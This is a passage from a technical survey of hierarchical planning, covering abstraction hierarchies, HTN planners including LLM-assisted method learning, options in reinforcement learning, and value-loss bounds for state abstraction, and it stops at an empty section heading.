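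Bacchus and Yang's analysis implies that a planner should usually check the details most likely to cause failure first. If a company wants to build a factory abroad and the government refuses permission at the start, the company has little work to redo. If the refusal comes after it has designed the building and hired the staff, it has much more. Bacchus and Yang show that, for a fixed set of refinement probabilities, a planner spends less time searching dead ends when the lower probabilities are near the top of the hierarchy.

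They used these results to build HIGHPOINT, which starts from ALPINE's hierarchies and tests them on sample problems. It estimates how often plans at one level can be refined at the next, then merges or reorders levels to reduce backtracking. In their experiments, HIGHPOINT's hierarchies performed significantly better than ALPINE's.

### When a guaranteed refinement is exponentially long

The downward refinement property guarantees that a refinement exists, but the refinement may be very long. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed a problem in which long refinements make abstraction far worse than flat search.

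Their problem works like a row of switches arranged in pairs. Every switch is off at first, and the goal is to turn on both switches in the last pair. The planner can flip the left switch of a pair only when both switches in the previous pair are on, and the right switch only when both are off. It can flip the switches in the first pair at any time.

With two pairs, the best plan takes four steps. The planner first flips the right switch of the last pair, which it can do because the first pair is off. It then turns on the first pair and flips the left switch of the last pair. If the planner flips the left switch before the right one, it has to turn on the first pair for the left switch and turn it off again for the right one, so the plan takes six steps.

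With more pairs, the difference multiplies. Let L(n) be the number of steps for n switches. If the hierarchy puts the right switch of each pair above the left one, the planner has to prepare the previous pair only once:

L(n) = 2 + L(n − 2), which gives L(n) = n

If the hierarchy puts the left switch first, the planner has to turn the previous pair on and then off again, and each of those tasks involves the same double preparation one pair further back:

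L(n) = 2 + 2L(n − 2), which gives L(n) = 2^(n/2+1) − 2

With 20 switches, one hierarchy leads to a plan of 20 steps and the other to a plan of 2,046. With 40 switches, the first plan has 40 steps and the second has more than two million. Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, so the planner never reaches a dead end that might lead it to try a different order. With the second hierarchy, it repeatedly does and undoes the same preparations, like someone who opens a wall to replace the wiring, closes it, and then opens it again to replace the pipes.

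Bäckström and Jonsson prove that an existing flat planner solves the problem in polynomial time if it reuses actions already in the plan before adding new ones, so using the bad hierarchy is exponentially worse than using no hierarchy.

Neither ALPINE nor HIGHPOINT can distinguish the two hierarchies. ALPINE's rules do not specify which switch in a pair should come first, so it chooses arbitrarily. HIGHPOINT relies on how often refinement succeeds, but refinement always succeeds with both hierarchies. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that choosing the best hierarchy that ALPINE allows is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

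They designed the example to show how badly the method can perform, and it does not show how often real problems have this structure. They argue that it is no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi, and still regard abstraction as a powerful tool in many cases. The example violates only the condition that the final plan should be close to the shortest. That condition may be especially hard for a bounded planner to check, because it would have to estimate the length of the shortest plan before finding any plan.

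### Using the simplified problem as an estimate

Refinement was once the dominant use of abstraction in planning. In a later paper, *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson report that heuristics had largely replaced it, although they saw signs of a revival. Refinement was still used to find paths and to check computer systems for errors.

A planner that uses abstraction as a heuristic solves a simplified problem and takes the length of the abstract plan as an estimate of the distance to the goal. It uses this estimate to guide a search through primitive actions instead of refining the abstract plan, so the estimate can be useful even if the abstract plan has no working refinement. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, standard search methods can use it to find a shortest plan, which refinement cannot guarantee. The disadvantage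 is that the planner again searches one primitive action at a time, and this search usually grows exponentially.

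## Breaking tasks down by known methods: hierarchical task networks

ABSTRIPS and ALPINE simplify a problem by leaving out facts, but they still have to search for an outline of the solution. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a stock of standard ways to do things. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) report in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that most practical planning systems of the previous fifteen years had worked this way.

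### Tasks and methods

An agent can carry out a primitive task with a single action, such as flying from one airport to another. A compound task, such as travelling to a distant city, needs several actions, so the planner first has to break it down using a method. A method lists the subtasks and the preconditions for using it, and one compound task can have several methods. Planning ends when only primitive tasks remain and the agent can carry them out in order.

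An HTN planner therefore tries to accomplish tasks, while a classical planner tries to reach a state. In an example from Erol and colleagues, someone who buys a house reaches the state of having one but hasn't accomplished the task of building it. A round trip to New York is even harder to describe as a goal state, because the traveller finishes where they started.

### From one task to a list of actions

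Nau (2012), in *Hierarchical Planning*, a set of course slides, works through a trip from the University of Maryland to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The planner has two methods for travelling from one place to another:

- **Air travel** applies if the places are far apart and each has an airport. The subtasks are to buy a ticket, travel to the first airport, fly, and travel from the second airport to the destination.
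- **Taxi travel** applies if the places are not far apart. The subtasks are to get a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver.

At first the task list contains only "travel from Maryland to UCLA". The places are far apart, so the planner uses the air travel method, which replaces that task with four subtasks. Buying a ticket is primitive, so the planner adds it directly to the plan. Travelling to Baltimore airport is a compound task, and only the taxi method applies, which adds three actions. The flight is primitive, and a second taxi trip, from the arrival airport to UCLA, adds three more actions, for a total of eight.

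Only one method applied at each point, so the planner never had to search. Now suppose the traveller has $20 left after buying the ticket, and a $5 bus also goes to Baltimore airport. In another of Nau's examples, a taxi costs $1.50 plus 50 cents a mile, so the 30-mile ride to the airport would cost $16.50. The planner tries the taxi first and adds the flight, but the remaining $3.50 won't cover the $7.50 fare for the 12-mile ride to UCLA. No other method applies there, so the planner backtracks to the last choice that had an alternative and takes the bus instead. That leaves $15, which is enough for the final taxi.

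Even with this mistake, the planner had to consider only two ways of making the trip. A flat planner with ten actions available at each step would face 100 million sequences of eight actions.

### SHOP, and where the saving comes from

SHOP, which Nau and colleagues published in 1999, plans tasks in the order the agent will carry them out. It breaks the first task all the way down to actions before starting on the second. It therefore always has the full state at the point it has reached, including how much money is left, so a precondition can include a calculation such as a taxi fare. However, SHOP may detect a problem late, as with the second taxi.

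According to Nau's slides, methods can speed up planning by "many orders of magnitude", allowing a planner to finish in polynomial time where it would need exponential time without them. SHOP2, SHOP's successor, won an award at an international planning competition in 2002. *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks From Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks* (Hogg, 2011) tested methods that a program had learned from examples. In four of five deterministic domains, planning with those methods was much faster than planning without any.

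The methods save work because of what they contain, not because they form a hierarchy. A construction by Erol and colleagues shows this by turning any classical planning problem into a single compound task, "do something". Each available action gets a method that performs the action and then repeats the task, and one more method lets the planner stop. Every possible sequence of actions is then a way to do something, so the planner has a hierarchy but still has to search as a flat planner would. The air travel method saves work because its author knew how people fly to distant cities and ruled out almost everything else in advance.

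In *Search Complexities for HTN Planning*, Alford (2013) translated methods into a form that a classical planner could use and found that even small, incomplete sets of them could greatly improve the planner's performance.

An HTN planner normally considers only plans that its methods can produce. Erol and colleagues imagine a traveller without a driving licence who wants to be in New York. A classical planner might propose that the traveller learn to drive. Whoever writes the methods for an HTN planner can exclude this plan if they think it is absurd. They may also exclude a good plan by accident, and extra computation will not recover it. A planner with good methods for raising money or winning elections could therefore produce very long plans with little search, but only plans that its methods already allow.

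### Why some task networks are undecidable

The trip has a fixed order of tasks, but HTN planners can also mix the subtasks of different tasks, like a cook who chops vegetables while the oven heats. Erol and colleagues proved that, without further restrictions, planning is then undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may never end.

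This is surprising because the proof needs only a finite number of states. In classical planning, a plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop that can be cut out, so the planner has only a finite number of plans to check. An HTN planner can't always cut out the loop because the task may require it, as a round trip to New York does.

The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. Methods can act as grammar rules, with compound tasks as the symbols that the rules expand and primitive tasks as the letters. Erol and colleagues give the planner two top-level tasks, one for each of two grammars. They choose the preconditions so that whenever the planner adds a letter from the first grammar, its next action must add the same letter from the second. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm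 can decide this for every pair of such grammars.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable:

- No task can reappear among its own subtasks, however far down. The planner can then break tasks down only to a limited depth. Manufacturing often fits this pattern, because a factory makes the components first and then assembles them.
- All tasks have a fixed order, so the planner must finish one before it starts the next. The trip to UCLA meets this condition.
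- Each list of tasks contains at most one compound task, with a fixed place in the order. Planning is then exactly as hard as classical planning.

HTN planning also becomes decidable if the planner can insert actions that no method calls for, as *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows.

Fixing the order of tasks makes the problem decidable, but the algorithm that Erol and colleagues describe can still take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. These are worst cases, however, and few practical planning problems encode a pair of grammars. The result matters here mainly because it shows that the difficulty comes from interactions between tasks, which also undermined the linear search in Knoblock's analysis.

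### Proving that an abstract plan will work

A method specifies how to break a task down but not all the possible outcomes, so a planner may have to work out every detail of a plan to learn whether it is feasible. A planner that commits to a plan sooner may find that it doesn't work. *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, by Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, gives the example of a one-armed robot that has to put a cookbook on a shelf and take a remote control off it. If the robot decides to move the book first, the book may block the remote.

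Marthi, Russell and Wolfe solve this by giving the planner a description of the states that each large step can lead to. On the trip to UCLA, "travel to Baltimore airport" can leave the traveller with either $3.50 or $15. The planner will choose between the taxi and the bus itself, so it needs only one of these outcomes to be good enough. They call the descriptions "angelic" because the planner can resolve the uncertainty in its own favour. Since $15 covers the final taxi ride, the planner can prove that the trip is possible before it decides how to reach the airport.

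For most large steps, the exact set of reachable states is too complicated to write down. The planner uses two approximations instead. An optimistic description includes every state the step could reach, and perhaps some that it couldn't. A pessimistic description includes only states that the step can definitely reach, but may miss some. The planner applies the descriptions of each step in turn and checks the states at the end:

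1. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some refinement works, so the planner can commit to the plan and fill in the details later.
2. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, no refinement works, so the planner can discard the plan.
3. Otherwise, it refines one of the steps and checks again.

For the journey to the airport, a pessimistic description might include only the bus, which is enough to prove that the traveller can get there. An optimistic one might allow the traveller to arrive with any amount up to $20. If the last taxi cost $25, the planner could reject the whole plan at once.

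Every plan that passes the first test has a working refinement, so the downward refinement property holds for the plans the planner commits to. The descriptions can also include limits on cost, which let the planner prove that one abstract plan is better than another.

In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell measured the benefit on a simulated robot that moves objects between tables. They compared four planners, each required to find the best plan available to it. LAMA is a flat planner, and SAHTN uses methods without angelic descriptions. AHA\* uses methods with optimistic descriptions, and DASH-A\* also reuses its solutions to recurring subproblems. The table gives median times in seconds.

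| Objects | Steps in the best plan | LAMA | SAHTN | AHA\* | DASH-A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 1.8 | 45.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 53 | 28.5 | 178.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72 | 382.0 | 656.8 | 51.0 | 8.0 |

With three objects, DASH-A\* was almost 50 times faster than the flat planner, but SAHTN was slower than the flat planner in every row of the results. The methods alone did not narrow the search enough, because each large step could still lead to very many states. These tests used only optimistic descriptions, so they measure the benefit of discarding bad plans early, not the benefit of committing to good ones.

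The descriptions also have to be fairly accurate. The optimistic descriptions were weak in a version of the task with continuous positions and a realistic robot arm, where AHA\* took 235 seconds to plan for three objects, compared with 18 for SAHTN and 29 for DASH-A\*.

### Where the methods come from

A standard HTN planner needs a method for every compound task in every situation where it might have to perform that task. Experts have usually written these methods by hand, which takes a lot of work and a good understanding of the domain.

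A program can also learn methods from solved problems. Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter (2008) introduced HTN-MAKER, which takes a set of solutions and a list of tasks with their preconditions and effects. It finds the parts of each solution that accomplish one of the tasks and builds methods from them. For example, it could learn from a delivery plan that loading a truck, driving it and unloading it is a way to move a package across a city. In *Learning to do HTN planning*, Ilghami, Nau and Munoz-Avila (2006) learned methods from an expert's plans, and about 200 plans were enough in most of their experiments. Both approaches require someone to solve the example problems first.

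More recently, researchers have used language models to propose the missing methods. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes an HTN planner that queries ChatGPT for a sequence of actions whenever it has no method that works. The planner then adds a verifier task, a dummy action that changes nothing but has the original task's intended effects as its preconditions. If ChatGPT's sequence doesn't produce those effects, the verifier task cannot run and the planner rejects the sequence. Any plan that ChatHTN returns is therefore correct according to its model of the domain, but the planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

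Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested one problem in each of three domains and allowed up to five attempts. When they removed every method for a low-level task, ChatHTN usually succeeded on the first attempt. When they removed those for the top-level task of delivering a package to another city, it needed four. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often newer models would fail.

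ChatHTN had to query ChatGPT again each time the same kind of gap appeared. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) made the planner learn a general method from each answer that passed the check. Suppose ChatGPT gives the steps for a drone to rescue a survivor called Maria. The program replaces Maria and her location with variables, then works backwards through the actions to find what must be true for them to succeed. It can then plan John's rescue without another query. A query takes several seconds, while applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. In two domains, learning reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before.

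The learned methods were still narrow because they could contain only primitive tasks. If an example had two survivors in one place, the program would learn a method that rescued exactly two. The program also often failed when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan as one long sequence of actions.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, addressed both problems. They allowed methods to contain compound tasks and had the planner learn from tiny problems before it attempted larger ones. A language model solves each tiny problem and marks which actions accomplish which task. After a program checks the solution, the planner learns the lowest-level tasks first and then the tasks built from them. In a factory domain, the training problems averaged 54 facts, while the largest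 test problems contained 2,082.

Without this preparation, the planner failed on the medium and large problems in two of the four domains. The language model sometimes produced steps that looked reasonable locally but led to a dead end much later, and the planner used up its limit of 30 queries while backtracking. One of these domains was a copy of a transport domain with the familiar words replaced by random ones. The planner could solve the original without preparation, so its success there probably depended partly on the familiar words.

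A set of training problems chosen by a human expert worked even better, and the planner then needed no queries during the test. In every version, people also supplied the list of tasks and defined what each should achieve. The language model had to find ways to complete these tasks, such as moving a package by truck, but did not have to work out which tasks would be useful.

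## Planning with multi-step actions: options in reinforcement learning

In Nau's example, the flight to Los Angeles is a single step with a guaranteed result. Real flights get cancelled, and a traveller whose plan is a fixed list of actions then has to plan again. In a Markov decision process, where an action can have several outcomes, a large step needs rules for responding to whatever happens along the way. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined the standard version of such a step for reinforcement learning, called an option.

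### The three parts of an option

An option consists of:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start it;
- an internal policy, which the agent follows while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

Sutton and colleagues give opening a door as an example of an option. The option can start wherever there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. Its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob. If the hand slips, the policy still gives an action for the new position, which a fixed sequence of movements would not. The initiation set limits which states the policy has to cover. For example, a policy for docking a robot with its battery charger may need to work only where the robot can see the charger.

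An option's policy can choose other options as well as primitive actions, so options can form a hierarchy with many levels. A primitive action counts as an option that always stops after one step. A planner can therefore use the same equations for actions of very different durations, such as a muscle twitch and a trip to a distant city.

### Predicting where an option leads

To plan with an option, the agent needs to know how much reward it will collect on the way, where the option will stop and how long it will take. Sutton and colleagues put this information into a model with two parts. For an option o that starts in state s and stops after k steps, they are

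r(s, o) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k

p(s′ | s, o) = sum over k of γ^k × (probability that o stops in s′ after k steps)

The second quantity combines the probability of reaching s′ with the discount for the time it takes. Suppose an option always brings a robot to the same doorway, half the time in four steps and half the time in six. With γ = 0.9, the model's entry for the doorway is 0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.9^6, or about 0.59. When the robot starts the option, the value of being at the doorway is therefore discounted to about 59 per cent.

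The best value the agent can get from a state, using only a given set of options, then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of others:

V(s) = maximum over o of [r(s, o) + sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, o) × V(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the reward that the best available option collects, plus the discounted value of the state where that option stops. The states in between don't appear in the equation, so the planner can ignore them.

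If the models are correct, the agent will achieve the value it computes this way. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning on simplified states, which generally offers no such guarantee. But the value may be lower than the best the agent could get by choosing every primitive action separately.

### Why options reduce the number of passes

Value iteration is a common way to solve the Bellman equation. The planner starts with a guess for the value of every state. It then replaces every guess with the right-hand side of the equation and repeats this pass until the values settle.

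Suppose the only reward is at the goal and the value estimates for all other states start at zero. The first pass corrects the estimates for states one step from the goal, the second corrects those two steps away, and so on. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) that, when actions are deterministic and there is no discounting, correcting a state's estimate takes exactly as many passes as there are steps in the shortest route from that state to the goal. A state 1,000 steps away therefore takes 1,000 passes, or about 20 if the planner has 50-step options that fit end to end along the route.

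Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid divided into four rooms, with a hallway square between each neighbouring pair. The agent could move in four directions, but a third of its moves went the wrong way. In each room it also had two options, each leading to one of the room's exits. When the goal was in a hallway, the planner found the best route from every square in two passes using these options. After two passes with primitive actions, most squares still had their starting value of zero. Each pass also took less computation with the options, because the planner compared two choices per square instead of four.

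They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where none of the options stopped. With the options alone, the planner could not fully solve the problem. With both options and primitive actions, it worked outwards one square at a time for two passes, until it reached a hallway, and then one room at a time. By the fourth pass it had nearly correct values everywhere.

Options make value iteration much faster, but not exponentially faster. Li and colleagues show that its computation time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the route. It doesn't grow as b^d because value iteration doesn't enumerate sequences of actions. Options reduce only the length of the route, and the number of states is often the bigger problem. A world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states, and even one pass through them may take too long. A planner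 in such a world usually has to search forward from its present state, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

### Looking further ahead with the same number of choices

With γ = 0.99, the planning horizon is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 primitive actions. After a 50-step option, later rewards count for 0.99^50, or about 0.605, of their face value. The horizon measured in options is therefore

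1/(1 − 0.605) ≈ 2.5

Two and a half options cover about 127 steps, which is close to the original 100 but slightly higher because this count ignores discounting within each option. With ten primitive actions, a flat search to the horizon would have to cover 10^100 sequences, while a search three choices deep over ten options covers 1,000.

Limiting planning depth therefore does not limit how much time a plan can cover. If a planner can look only three choices ahead, its plans cover three time steps with primitive actions and 150 with options that last 50 steps each. To defend the search barrier, a sceptic would have to explain why the planner lacks suitable long options or why it can't predict where they lead. The second explanation would be a form of the prediction barrier.

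Options have to get longer as the horizon grows. If γ is 0.9998, the agent considers events roughly 5,000 steps ahead, so it still has to make 100 choices among 50-step options. To reduce that to two or three choices, it needs options that last about 2,500 steps, perhaps built from the 50-step ones. Knoblock's planner likewise needed more levels of abstraction for longer plans.

An agent that plans with multi-step options can still change course before an option ends, just as someone who has planned to go to the office and then the post office can turn back for an umbrella. Sutton and colleagues have the agent compare, at every time step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of stopping and choosing again. They prove that an agent that switches whenever stopping has the higher value does at least as well as one that always finishes the option it started.

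### How fast the values converge

The four-room grid is small enough for a planner to update every state. *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions* (Mann, Mannor and Precup, 2015) analyzes how quickly a planner's errors shrink when there are too many states for that and it has to update a sample of them and estimate the rest.

With primitive actions, each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If every option lasts at least d steps, this bound falls to γ^d. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to 1 per cent of its initial value can take 459 passes with primitive actions, but no more than 10 with 50-step options. The faster rate applies when the planner has only the long options, and planning then converges to the best policy those options allow, which may be poor.

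Keeping the primitive actions avoids that loss, but the guarantee of faster convergence then depends on the starting estimates. Mann and colleagues prove it for estimates that start too low. Value iteration always takes the highest estimate available, and in this case a long option that brings back information about a distant reward produces a higher one, so the planner uses it at once. When the starting estimates are too high, the planner keeps choosing actions that lead to nearby overestimated states, and those overestimates may shrink by only 1 per cent per pass.

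When the initial value estimates are low, even a few long options can help. *Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options* (Mann and Mannor, 2014) had already found that options can help even if they are sparse and suboptimal. In the later analysis, if the planner can always reach a nearly optimal 50-step option within four choices, 20 passes guarantee as tight a bound on this part of the error as 216 passes with primitive actions alone.

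These results count passes, not computing time. If the planner predicts the result of a 50-step option by simulating all 50 steps, ten passes with options involve about as much simulation per choice as 459 passes without them. Mann and colleagues describe several ways options can still save computing time. The planner may compute each option's model once and reuse it, it may have fewer options than primitive actions to compare, or fitting the estimates may take up more of each pass than simulation does. The time spent obtaining the options also counts, unless an expert supplies them.

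### Repeated regions with few exits

Whether good options exist depends on the environment. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues consider a world divided into regions. They find that planning takes less computation when the regions are small or repeat one another, and when there are few exit states, through which the agent passes from one region to another.

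Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building with many floors. If several floors have the same layout, the robot can solve one of them and reuse the solution. If the only ways off a floor are a lift and a staircase, it can plan its route through the building by considering only the lifts and staircases.

The planning method has two stages:

1. For each kind of region, the planner assigns various values to the exits and computes the best option for each assignment. For example, a high value on the lift produces an option that collects rubbish on the way to the lift.
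2. It then plans over the exit states alone, using these options as its actions.

Let M be the number of states in the largest region (including its exits), K the number of different kinds of region, E the total number of exit states, X the number of value assignments per kind of region, A the number of primitive actions and S the total number of states. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are

flat planning: S² × A × M

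planning with options: K × X × M³ × A + E² × X × M

Suppose a robot with four actions plans in a building with about 10,000 locations, 100 on each of 100 floors. There are two floor layouts, each floor contributes two exits, and the planner tries four value assignments. Flat planning takes about 40 billion units of computation, while planning with options takes about 48 million, roughly 800 times less. If every floor had a different layout, the advantage would fall to a factor of about 25. If there were still two layouts but each floor had 50 exits, it would fall to a factor of about four, and probably lower, because the planner would need more value assignments to represent so many exits.

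The calculation assumes the planner already knows where the regions are and which ones match. The planner loses some value if none of the assignments it tries is good.

### When abstraction can shorten the horizon

The calculation with 50-step options assumed that every option takes about the same time. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) ask when a simplified model of the world can have a shorter horizon than the original. In their framework, each abstract state stands for a region of detailed states, and an option carries the agent from one region to the next. The abstract model has its own discount factor, γ̄, which can't exceed the original γ. A lower γ̄ means a shorter horizon.

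Their Proposition 7 applies to abstract models that never underestimate what the agent can achieve. It requires that, for every option and every point where the agent can enter a region,

h ≥ (1 − γ̄) × max(1, V)

Here h is the share of total discounted time that the option spends in the region before leaving, and V is the discounted reward it collects there. If the agent leaves after exactly k steps, h = 1 − γ^k, and the condition simplifies to γ̄ ≥ γ^k when V is at most 1. If γ = 0.99 and the region takes 50 steps to cross, γ̄ can be as low as 0.605, which gives the same horizon of 2.5 choices as before.

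Because the condition covers every option, the quickest exit from any region sets the limit. If the agent can enter some region and leave it one step later, γ̄ has to be 0.99 and the horizon doesn't shrink. A division of a building into rooms could fail this way if one room had two doors side by side. The limit is this strict because the whole abstract model has to use one discount factor. Sutton and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each option its own discount, based on how long it takes.

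Frequent rewards also limit how much the horizon can shrink. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to cross a region and collects a discounted total reward of 10 there. The horizon of the abstract model is then at least V/h = 10/0.395, or about 25 choices instead of 2.5. If the agent received the maximum reward of 1 at every step, the horizon would not shrink at all. This part of the result depends on the framework's convention of limiting the reward for each step to 1 in both the abstract and detailed models. A region full of rewards therefore has to take up many abstract steps.

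Cipollone and colleagues conclude that an abstraction can compress time only if both moves between regions are slow compared with moves within them and rewards are sparse. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee compression. Projects with a single large reward at the end, such as election campaigns, fit the sparse-reward condition better than work that pays a little every hour.

### How options can make an agent slower

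Adding options to the primitive actions increases the branching factor. Suppose a planner has ten primitive actions and adds ten options that don't help with the present problem. When it searches for a plan of ten primitive actions, there are now 20^10 possible sequences instead of 10^10, about a thousand times as many.

For an agent that learns from experience it has already gathered, Li and colleagues measure the difficulty as the number of actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. If an agent with four primitive actions gains eight options, it has three times as many choices, so the options reduce this difficulty only if they cut the average solution to less than a third of its length. This is possible only if solutions to different problems have parts in common. In their experiments, fixed action sequences and options learned by neural networks both helped less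 when the solutions had less repeated structure.

Options can also distort how a learner explores. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), an agent in a four-room grid had to find a goal near the corner of the last room, at least five steps from any doorway. It had four primitive actions and four options, each leading to a different doorway from anywhere on the grid. Until the agent had found the goal once, it chose at random, and every option it chose took it back to a doorway. To reach the goal from there, it had to choose at least five primitive actions in a row. The chance of choosing five in a row was only about 1 in 32, and the agent also had to move in the right direction. It learned far more slowly than an agent without options.

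The same options helped when the agent received them after 20 attempts, or when it couldn't use them in the room with the goal. One of the fastest-learning agents used only options in the first three rooms and only primitive actions in the last, so it didn't have to explore most of the grid. But its designer had to know where the goal was.

Jong and colleagues also tested agents that started with high value estimates for every choice, a standard way to make a learner try all its actions. Options then made no difference, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to test every alternative. In another experiment, an agent that reviewed its stored experience improved just as much without options as with them. Some earlier studies had combined options with this kind of review, so part of the improvement they attributed to options may have come from the review.

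Removing the primitive actions keeps the number of choices low, but it can rule out good policies. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the movements, but it may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push. A robot that can still choose its own movements might open it.

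### Options in recent learning systems

Despite their theoretical advantages, options had played little part in the best-known successes of reinforcement learning by 2024. Li and colleagues list several that did not use them, including beating human players at every game in a standard Atari collection, finding faster methods for multiplying matrices, and training language models on human preferences. They say this is partly because it is hard to know in advance whether options will help.

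Klissarov and colleagues survey more recent work, much of it with deep neural networks. They credit hierarchies designed by experts with large improvements in exploration, learning and generalisation. They are more cautious about agents that have to find their own options, and describe a common pitfall in which discovering the hierarchy takes more data and computation than solving the problem without one. An agent can reduce the data and computation it needs by drawing on recordings of earlier behaviour or on a language model. For example, a robot with a language model can plan over skills described in words, such as "reach the stairs", instead of searching through motor commands.

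Klissarov and colleagues describe another benefit of options for agents that plan with a learned model. Each time such an agent predicts the next state, it may be slightly wrong, and the errors build up. A model of a 50-step option replaces 50 predictions with one, so fewer errors accumulate, but that model has to be accurate.

Whether options save effort overall depends on how often the agent reuses them. Suppose finding a set of options takes as much effort as solving 20 tasks by flat planning, and each task then takes a tenth of the effort it did before. The options save effort overall from the 23rd task onwards. If the agent has only one task, flat planning takes less effort, provided the task is small enough for flat planning to solve.

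## How much value a coarser description of the world loses

Options shorten a plan but leave the number of states unchanged. State abstraction reduces that number by treating several states as one. A plan made with the merged states may be worse than the best plan for the full model, and the reward the agent loses as a result is called value loss.

Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). To plan, the agent also needs rewards and transition probabilities for the abstract states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, take a weighted average over the merged states. If an action earns 1 in one state and 0 in another, and the two have equal weight, it earns 0.5 in the merged state. The agent finds the best policy for this smaller model. In each detailed state s, it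 then takes the action that the policy gives for φ(s). The value loss in s is

V\*(s) − V^φ(s)

where V\*(s) is the value of the best policy for the full model, and V^φ(s) is the value the agent really gets by following the abstract policy.

### Merging equivalent states

An exact abstraction merges states only if they are identical in some respect. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted earlier methods into five kinds, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list again. From the strictest kind to the loosest, merged states must share:

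- the reward and the transition probabilities for every action;
- the value of every action under every policy;
- the value of every action under the best policy;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

Planning with any of the first four produces a policy that is optimal in the full model, but planning with the fifth may not. Suppose the best action at each of two bus stops is to board the next bus, but the wait is a minute at one stop and an hour at the other. An agent that merges the stops will still board the bus at either one, but it cannot tell which stop to walk to.

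In an example from Walsh and colleagues, each state has a grid position, a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always costs the same, so the agent can ignore the counter. Raising the colour costs more for some colours than for others, but it is never worth doing. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action therefore has to keep the colour, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop it. With 100 colours and 100 counter values, each grid position has 10,000 states, which the first abstraction reduces to 100 and the second to one. The loosest kind of abstraction also drops one of the two grid coordinates, and the agent then finds a suboptimal policy.

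Exact abstraction works well when a problem contains a lot of repetition. On a grid with ten rows and four columns, where the only reward is at the top, Abel and colleagues could merge each row into a single state without losing any value. But in a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact abstraction couldn't merge any of them.

### Merging similar states

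An approximate abstraction also merges states that are nearly equivalent. The main theorem of Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman concerns optimal action values. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the greatest possible value is 1/(1−γ). If the agent merges states only when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action, then

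value loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, they work out as follows:

1. Averaging over merged states introduces an error of at most ε at each time step. Later errors count for less, so the total error in an abstract action value is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), which is 0.1.
2. The agent may overestimate a bad action by that amount and underestimate the best one by the same amount. Choosing the wrong action therefore costs at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2.
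3. The agent may make such a mistake at every time step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the loss by 1/(1−γ) again, which gives 20.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. The table keeps ε at 0.001.

| γ | Planning horizon in steps | Limit on value loss | Greatest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

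In the last row, the theorem allows a loss of 2,000 when the agent has at most 1,000 to lose, so it provides no information. For the bound to be informative, it has to be lower than the greatest possible value:

2ε/(1 − γ)² < 1/(1 − γ), which gives ε < (1 − γ)/2

The largest useful ε is therefore 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 for γ = 0.999, so merged states must be ten times more similar when the horizon is ten times longer. The requirement is even stricter relative to the action values, which can also grow with the horizon. The largest useful ε is one part in 20,000 of the greatest possible value at the shorter horizon and one part in two million at the longer one.

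### How much value agents lost in practice

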